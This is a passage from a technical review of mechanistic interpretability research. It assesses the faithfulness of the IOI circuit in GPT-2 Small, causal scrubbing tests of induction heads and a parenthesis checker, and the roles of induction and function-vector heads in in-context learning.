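They argue that some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of specific connections at specific positions, so a test should ablate connections at those positions. A perfectly faithful circuit would score 100 percent, and a score of 120 percent is as far off as 80 percent. The position-specific test gave a median score well over 100 percent, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

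Other choices depend on the researcher's question. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the mechanism that decides to output a name. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit can omit that mechanism. Miller and colleagues therefore think that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only if the researcher also specifies the ablation. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that separates every path through the network, often takes too much compute for a model with many layers.

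A faithfulness score can also favour the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of the IOI circuit by swapping some of its edges for edges outside it, then compared the variants in pairs. When they scored faithfulness by resampling, the variant with the better score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts in 6.1 percent of pairs. The figure was 24.7 percent with mean ablation and 19.5 percent with zero ablation. They always measured agreement by resampling, which probably explains part of the gap between the methods.

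The same study found that the original circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99 percent of the new prompts. This is compatible with the uneven scores that Miller and colleagues found, because a circuit can choose the same name as the model with half or twice the margin. On these templates, the circuit is very accurate about which name GPT-2 Small will choose but much less accurate about how strongly the model prefers that name.

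### Stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three statistical tests. Their equivalence test requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other about equally often:

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 1/2| < 0.1

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, some of the relevant computation lies outside the circuit. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and compares each original edge with the edges on that path. Removing an original edge should have a larger effect than removing an added one.

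Two circuits that engineers had built by hand into tiny transformers passed all three tests. The IOI circuit passed none, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of its edges with little effect on faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because they tested whole heads rather than edges and could choose which other heads to remove first.

The tests are demanding. A circuit that beat the model by a tiny, unimportant margin on every prompt would fail the equivalence test. The IOI circuit did well on easier comparisons. It was more faithful than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

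### Why some heads lower the right answer

The two negative name movers push down the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general description of one of the two, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), based on its behaviour on ordinary web text. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both papers.

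The phrase "All's fair in love and" shows how the head works. Earlier components predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. To measure how much of the head's behaviour it explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and recorded how far the model's predictions moved. They compared this with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect on the output:

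share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head ablated)

Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the prediction of a token that has already appeared, explained 76.9 percent of head 10.7's effect. On an indirect-object prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head suppresses it. The original measurements stand, but the head that seemed to oppose the task does the same thing on other text. Hedging may still be part of why such heads form. Without head 10.7's direct effect, the model changes from overconfident to underconfident, though McDougall and colleagues say this could be a side effect.

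Copy suppression helps with the task in Pythia, another family of models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that Pythia already strongly predicts both names by the time the copy-suppression heads act. The heads mainly suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A label such as "negative" therefore describes a head's effect on one task in one model.

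### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent. Other heads had made up for the loss, an effect now known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head itself adds to that logit:

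self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the IOI task, the negative heads account for 39 percent of the repair after the name movers are ablated. Without the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers are already predicting. After the ablation, they attend to it more and copy it.

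Some of the repair happens without any other head or MLP changing. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of the repair on general text to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the logits that the other components produce all grow.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2 and Llama models, and also in Pythia models, which train without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation than before it.

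Self-repair makes it hard to say which heads belong to the IOI circuit. The eight backup heads contribute little in an undisturbed run, so a description of normal behaviour could omit most of them, but one that also predicts the results of ablations has to include them. Wang and colleagues included them, using a cut-off, which they called arbitrary, of 2 percent of the logit difference.

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

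If the model discards every name that occurs twice, an extra mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause in which John hands something over. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra mention was of John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The result is evidence, as they claimed, that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

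The result is also evidence against the algorithm. Both names occur twice, so discarding duplicates would leave no name to output, yet the model preferred "Mary" on about three-quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand what happens on these prompts, and left the circuit's behaviour on them to future work.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Nainani and colleagues, tests the circuit on two variants of the task, DoubleIO and TripleIO, whose prompts mention the indirect object two and three times. The circuit solved these prompts better than the full model did. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to the circuit's definition, which removes every path to the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". Those heads therefore never receive the repeated "Mary", so the repetition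 doesn't interfere with the circuit as it does with the full model. They call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the subject's second mention.

To find out how the full model solves the variants, the researchers restored some of the missing paths. Adding ten edges from the repeated "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model on DoubleIO, and TripleIO needed ten more for the third mention. They did not have to replace any of the original heads. The model therefore uses the components that Wang and colleagues identified beyond the original task, but the three-step algorithm describes the model only when a single name repeats.

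Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reported in 2024 that the IOI circuit also fails systematically on some ordinary prompts of the kind it should handle.

### Whether the circuit is unique

Several recent results make it doubtful that there is only one IOI circuit to find, though researchers commonly write "the IOI circuit". Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that several circuits, with different interpretations, could meet the usual criteria. In language models, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a search that penalises overlap between circuits and found multiple faithful circuits for a single task. For IOI itself, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families.

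The choice of examples can also change the answer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues about EAP-IG, an automated method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of each edge. Its circuits change markedly when researchers merely paraphrase the prompts. Anani and colleagues propose running the search many times on random subsets of the examples and keeping only the edges on which the runs agree. They prove that the result stays the same under a limited number of changes to the examples:

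number of changes = log(1.5 − t) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of dropping each example and t is the required level of agreement. If each run drops 90 percent of the examples and 95 percent of runs must agree, the guarantee covers any five additions, deletions or substitutions. On GPT-2 Small tasks including IOI, the stable circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges and were at least as accurate. However, the guarantee covers only stability, and a stable circuit may still be one of several.

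Different search methods find circuits that differ even more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG and a second method to find circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. The choice of method made more difference than the choice of task: circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

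Li and Subramani also tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

These automated circuits contain many MLP blocks, so the result does not directly apply to a circuit made only of attention heads. But there are signs of the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Head 10.7 suppresses copying in all kinds of text, and Wang and colleagues noticed that most of their name movers also influence predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens.

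### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different parts may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D", some other tokens, and then "A B C", and has to produce "D". They used five conditions, drawing the tokens from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed sample. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

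Much of the apparent specialisation in the circuits for rare and common tokens came from the search used to find them, since repeated searches on the same frequency band also gave different circuits. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and swapping internal activations between bands worked too. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

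Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. The team also warns that many studies score a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its components, instead of only the edges that the search selected. Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid how much the circuits differed.

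Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence that an IOI algorithm exists independently of any one list of heads. They searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Across model sizes, name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads later lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar in small and large models.

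Tigges and colleagues used only 70 IOI prompts, and they accepted a circuit once it reached 80 percent of the model's performance. Their finding supports a stable division of labour between types of head, but the specific heads and edges could still differ, and much of the behaviour could remain unexplained. The division was less clear in Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the output do not attend to either name.

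Claims that two models share a circuit can also depend on how tied scores are handled. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between the top-ranked attention heads of two small transformers trained on logic proofs. Many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them were included. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

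More than one set of heads and edges can probably reproduce the behaviour, though they may all implement the same broad algorithm. Nobody has shown that every faithful IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small implements that algorithm. Showing this would require applying the transfer tests of Bayat Makou and colleagues to circuits found by several search methods.

### The surviving claim and the missing check

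The claim is now limited to prompts from these templates in which one name repeats. On those prompts, with the MLPs left in place, the 26 heads produce most of GPT-2 Small's preference for the other name. None of the later tests overturned the roles of the name movers or the S-inhibition heads.

Wang and colleagues already had the prompts that would have exposed the algorithm's limits, but they ran only the full model on them. If they had also run the circuit and compared the two prompt by prompt, they could have shown in 2022 that the circuit was solving an easier problem than the model was.

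## What causal scrubbing found when it tested two explanations

The indirect-object circuit's score depended on what the researchers chose to ablate and how. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that leaves researchers fewer such choices. They write down their explanation precisely, and an algorithm works out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. The algorithm then swaps all of these activations at once and measures how much worse the network performs.

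Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, applied causal scrubbing to the standard account of induction heads and to its own account of a small network that checks parentheses. Both accounts were incomplete. The scores were also hard to interpret, as one of the method's developers later admitted.

### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the steps the researchers think the network carries out, and a mapping from each step to the part of the network that performs it. Any part of the network not mapped to a step counts as irrelevant.

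In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. The researchers think component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether at least one of the two numbers passed. Component C and the third number should be irrelevant.

Suppose the network is processing (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is correct, A's activation could come from (8, 0, 4) instead, because 8 is also greater than 3, and C's activation could come from any input. A should depend only on the first number, so changing the other two in A's input should make no difference.

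The second number still matters to B, so the algorithm has to change it for A without changing it for B. It does this by splitting the network into paths and giving each path its own copy of the input. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. For each component that feeds into the output and has a step in the hypothesis, pick a random input on which that step gives the same result as on the reference.
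3. For the components that have no step, pick any input at random and take their activations from it.
4. Repeat this for the components further back, using each newly picked input as the reference for its own path.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and record the loss.

Loss is the penalty that training minimises, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. After many runs, the researchers average the losses and compute the loss recovered:

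loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − full model's loss)

The baseline is the loss when the part under study contributes nothing useful. A score of 100 percent means that the swaps did not increase the loss on average, and 0 percent means that they raised it to the baseline. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the team's longer write-up, that the score is not really a fraction because it can fall outside this range.

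### The standard account of induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the head predicts "ley". (The model reads the name as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley".) Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021. Its simplest form needs two heads:

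- In an early layer, a previous-token head at the first "ley" adds to the residual stream the information that the token before it was "urs".
- In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms a query from that token. The query matches the key at the first "ley", so the head attends there, and it copies the value it finds, which raises the logit for "ley".

The heads have to be in different layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that no one-layer transformer can do the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be.

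The Redwood team studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They looked at attention patterns and identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They tested their explanation on web text, at tokens where induction tends to improve on a guess based on the current token alone.

The full model's loss on this text was 0.160. When the team gave the two induction heads activations from unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. A complete explanation of the heads would recover all of this 0.053 difference.

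In the standard account, the induction heads get their queries and values directly from the tokens, and their keys only from the previous-token head. The team tested these claims one at a time and then together. The table shows the percentage of loss recovered for the standard account and for the team's revisions of it.

| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
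| 1. Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Match on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads as they are | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Simplify those heads again | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The joint score of 35 percent corresponds to a loss of about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053). The claims about keys and values looked fairly good when tested separately, with values scoring 90 percent, but the account as a whole left almost two-thirds of the heads' contribution unexplained.

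### What each revision added

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which alters its representation in a predictable way. The team suspected that the induction heads had learned to use this altered representation. Version 1 therefore keeps the average effect of every first-layer head but takes the attention patterns from unrelated text. This improved the results most for the queries.

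Version 2 allows longer matches, because a match on two tokens is better evidence of a repeat than a match on one. In the Dursley example, "D" comes before both occurrences of "urs", so both tokens match. Both the queries and the keys improved when they could use the last three tokens.

The averages in these versions still misrepresented some heads. Three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, so their attention to the current position varies from text to text. The previous-token head also sometimes attends to other positions. Version 3 leaves all four heads unscrubbed where they feed the queries and keys. This raised the joint score to 91 percent but gave a much less specific account of what the heads do.

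In version 4, the team restored some of that detail. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same representation, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same result as attending to the current one. The team could therefore treat the three copy-seeking heads as if they attended only to the current token. They also went back to a fixed pattern for the previous-token head. The score dropped to 86 percent, but the hypothesis was far more specific. Adding a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as just after "a" or "an", raised the score to 89 percent.

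### The same heads on all tokens

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested induction heads in a model of the same design with a simpler form of causal scrubbing. Their hypotheses list the paths that matter without specifying what information they carry. The team used every token of the text and compared the loss on each token with the full model's, so that a lower loss on one token could not offset a higher loss on another.

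On this measure, the standard account explained 28.2 percent of the heads' effect. Adding the other first-layer heads at the current position, and at the preceding one for keys, raised the score to 48.6 percent, and adding three-token matching raised it to 55.2 percent. To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the individual tokens on which the patched model did worse, many of which were names that had already appeared in the article. They concluded that one of the two heads also "parrots", meaning it makes tokens from earlier in the text more likely whether or not the preceding tokens match. Adding this behavior to the explanation raised the score to 73.5 percent.

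Their figures imply that the three-token account explained about 76 percent of the effect on text where induction helps, but only 46 percent on text where copying any earlier token helps. So part of the shortfall came from the heads doing something besides induction, which an account of induction would not be expected to cover.

These results narrow the claim about induction heads. The two-step mechanism is real, but the tests contradict the simplified claim that it fully explains how the heads in this small model choose what to copy. Before revealing the joint score of 35 percent, the Redwood team asked some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's induction-heads paper to guess it, and their guesses were roughly right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that Elhage and colleagues had allowed for more complex mechanisms.

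Anthropic's researchers had removed induction heads and found that models became worse at using earlier text. This suggests that the heads matter but cannot show which inputs they rely on. To test that, researchers had to leave the heads in place and replace everything that shouldn't matter if the two-step account is correct.

### The parenthesis checker

The second network is a three-layer transformer with two heads in each layer. It reads up to 40 parentheses and estimates the probability that they balance. The team tested it on random sequences, 26 percent of which balance. It was 99.99 percent accurate and had a loss of 0.0003.

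In earlier unpublished work, the team had concluded that the network checks the sequence from right to left. Let pᵢ be the proportion of opening parentheses between position i and the end. The sequence balances if it passes two tests:

- Count test: p₁ = 1/2, so there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- Nesting test: pᵢ ≤ 1/2 at every position, so no parenthesis opens without closing later.

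The sequence "())(" passes the count test but fails the nesting test, because its last parenthesis is never closed. In the team's account, a head in the first layer computes the proportions, two later heads output the result of the count test, and another outputs the result of the nesting test.

The basic claim about the three later heads recovered 88 percent of the loss. The team then noticed that the two count heads also respond to whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. Adding this to the claim raised the recovered loss to 93 percent.

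The scores fell when the team specified how the heads get their information. Adding these details for the count heads gave a score of 88 percent. Adding a position-by-position account of the nesting head gave 77 percent, or 84 percent after the team corrected its account of how the first-layer head computes the proportions. Adding both sets of details gave 72 percent.

This drop is partly due to how strict the test is. The nesting head checks every position for a failure, and the scrubbing algorithm gives it an activation from a different sequence at each one. A single activation with a trace of imbalance can be enough to change the answer to "unbalanced". Testing the final version of the hypothesis mixed activations from as many as 51 inputs in one run.

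### Worse than a constant guess

A score of 72 percent sounds respectable, but it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. The baseline was 4.30, which the team got by shuffling the correct answers among the sequences. In a comment on the results, one of the authors pointed out that a program could do better without reading the parentheses at all. If it always gave a 26 percent chance of balance, its loss would be

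−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

The author still considered the score informative. The network is extremely confident, so each mistake after scrubbing greatly worsens the score. The author expected that rescaling alone would make the scrubbed outputs much better than the constant guess. A colleague replied that nobody else would care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

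The accuracy figures partly support the author. The scrubbed network was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed outputs therefore carry information about the sequence, but the advantage is small for an explanation of a network that almost never makes a mistake.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a network is usually right and very confident, the baseline loss is so high that even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100 percent. They suggest using the loss of a constant guess instead. For the parenthesis checker, that loss is 0.573. Using it as the baseline would lower the score of the best high-level account from 93 percent to about 48 percent, and the score of the detailed account from 72 percent to about −113 percent.

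### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can reveal through a low score that a hypothesis is missing something, but a high score does not show that the hypothesis is true. For the parenthesis checker, the version that left out the opening parenthesis scored 88 percent, which gave no sign that a condition was missing. Sequences with equal counts that start with a closing parenthesis are mostly too rare, or do too little damage, for the mistake to have a large effect. The algorithm also cannot distinguish two properties that coincide on every input in the dataset, because it makes the same swaps for both.

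Vague hypotheses also have an advantage because they permit fewer swaps. An extreme hypothesis could treat the whole parenthesis checker as a single step that decides whether the sequence balances. It would score 100 percent without explaining how the network makes that decision. Similarly, the hypothesis that a component sorts a list would pass however the component sorted it.

A more detailed hypothesis can score higher without being a better explanation. The team split the nesting head's input into several parts and drew each part from a different sequence, which raised the score from 77 to 84 percent. They did not think the explanation had improved. The score rose because mixing the parts diluted the stray signals of imbalance that had been causing errors.

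Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a network has to add up four numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A researcher wrongly claims that it ignores the last number. The algorithm therefore replaces that number at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
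| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100 percent. Comparing the errors case by case would show that it is false, because half of them have changed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the same effect in real text. One article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it does better on "Jazz", and this gain would mask a loss elsewhere if the results were averaged.

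Redwood Research proposed a defence in which an opponent adds details to the hypothesis, looking for those that change the score most. If the score depends on something the hypothesis left out, the opponent should be able to reveal it. But researchers can rewrite the network's computation in any form that gives the same outputs before they test it, for instance by splitting an activation into a part they can predict and a remainder. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. The opponent might choose a form incompatible with the original one, and the team did not know how to combine the two.

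### Using the scores

Variengien, a co-author of the indirect-object study, later applied causal scrubbing to that circuit, keeping only the direct interactions between its heads. The scrubbed model kept 22 percent of the original logit difference, plus or minus 64 percentage points. The original study had reported 87 percent under a looser test. Variengien didn't know how to interpret these numbers, but guessed that the published circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths matter but have no concise description.

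Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, expressed the same doubt in the comments on Redwood Research's post. A few months after publication, Shlegeris most regretted thinking that the meaning of the scores was clear. A score of 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The scores the researchers got could mean that the explanations were good enough to be useful, or that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless". Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

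Shi and colleagues' tests give a pass or fail instead of a percentage. A published circuit for completing Python function documentation passed their minimality test, which the indirect-object circuit had failed. Passing still depends on a threshold the researchers set, so the tests don't settle how complete an explanation has to be.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. It can be slow, because the algorithm revisits a component for every path that runs through it, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. In a later review, Shlegeris gave other reasons: the method is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field give little attention to whether their explanations are faithful. The negative results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris now doubts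 that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model.

Lawrence Chan, another co-author, replied that the method had been fairly successful on very small models. When Chan used it to check a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, the explanation held up quite well.

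## Whether induction heads account for in-context learning

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test how induction heads choose what to copy in one two-layer model. Anthropic's researchers had already suggested a much larger role for these heads, that they might produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Later experiments seem to give conflicting results on this, largely because researchers measure in-context learning in two ways.

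### Two measures of in-context learning

Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. For the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the correct answer is "Cairo".

The other measure uses ordinary text. A model usually predicts the 500th token of an article better than the 50th, because by then it has seen the names, the topic and the style. The token-loss difference records the improvement:

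token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described both measures and chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average, but one of their own results gives a reason to doubt this. After induction heads had formed, the difference was about 0.4 in every model, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters, whereas few-shot accuracy generally rises with size. Olsson and colleagues found the constant score strange and explained it by showing that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, long before token 50.

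### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues presented six arguments, based on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They called the evidence "preliminary and indirect" and graded each argument by type of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads produce the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
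|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | No evidence | No evidence | Plausibility |
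| The weights show how the heads would help | Weak, mechanistic | No evidence | No evidence |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not applicable | Not applicable | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The correlational evidence comes from an event early in training that Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, induction heads appeared, and the training loss showed a small bump. The difference never jumped in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads in the usual way.

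Olsson and colleagues warned that something else could cause both changes, such as the models learning a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so they could not time the changes precisely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) later reported that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Models trained with similar settings would therefore change at about the same time, so 34 matching cases are weaker evidence than 34 independent ones.

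To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They removed the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer by letting each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new key = s × (key of this token) + (1 − s) × (key of the previous token)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, one-layer models made the jump they otherwise never make, and two-layer models made it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that this tests whether forming the circuit causes the ability to develop, which removing heads from a trained model cannot do. But the outcome measure was again the token-loss difference, and Olsson and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment.

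The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The paper reported no ablations for large models, and noted that the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size.

Only a few cases, which Olsson and colleagues described as anecdotal, connected induction heads to few-shot tasks. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found an induction head that also helped with translation. Another helped sort pairs such as "June grape" and "blue pear" into numbered categories, and about 65 percent of its attention went to earlier examples of the right category.

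### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave a different explanation of few-shot learning. It found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples in the prompt.

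Researchers identify function-vector heads with a form of activation patching:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, and took the top 2 percent of heads for each type. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five.

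Induction heads and function-vector heads were related, although few heads belonged to both groups. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector measure. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove function-vector heads, which encode the task.

Yin and Steinhardt first replaced the outputs of between 1 and 20 percent of the heads with their averages, ignoring the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, fell most when they removed function-vector heads, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. They then repeated the experiment, this time sparing the top 2 percent of heads of whichever type they were not removing. In models with more than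 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two types had similar effects.

The ranking reversed on the token-loss difference. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from the earlier one mainly because of the choice of measure.

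Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three models of about 3 billion parameters, and their results by token position help to explain it. Beyond the first few tokens, the harm from removing function-vector heads stayed roughly level through the text. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing. An invented example shows the effect on the score:

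| Heads removed | Added loss at token 50 | Added loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Induction | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The function-vector heads matter more at both positions here, but the subtraction cancels their contribution.

The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how the model is built. Two of the three models reused layers, one by copying them during training and the other by running a block of layers twice. On both measures, these two relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three.

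### Evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also measured few-shot accuracy but reached a conclusion much closer to Anthropic's. They removed the top 1 or 3 percent of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and compared the results with those from removing random heads in the same layers.

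In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing 1 percent of its heads lowered its accuracy to 59.7 percent when the heads were induction heads and 85.9 percent when they were chosen at random. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, Llama-3-8B's improvement shrank by 63.8 percent after they removed 1 percent of its heads as induction heads, and by 11.8 percent after they removed as many random heads. The effect was weaker or absent on some other tasks.

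They did not check whether the removed heads also carried function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads without this check, they also found that induction heads matter more than random ones, so the two studies largely agree where their designs match.

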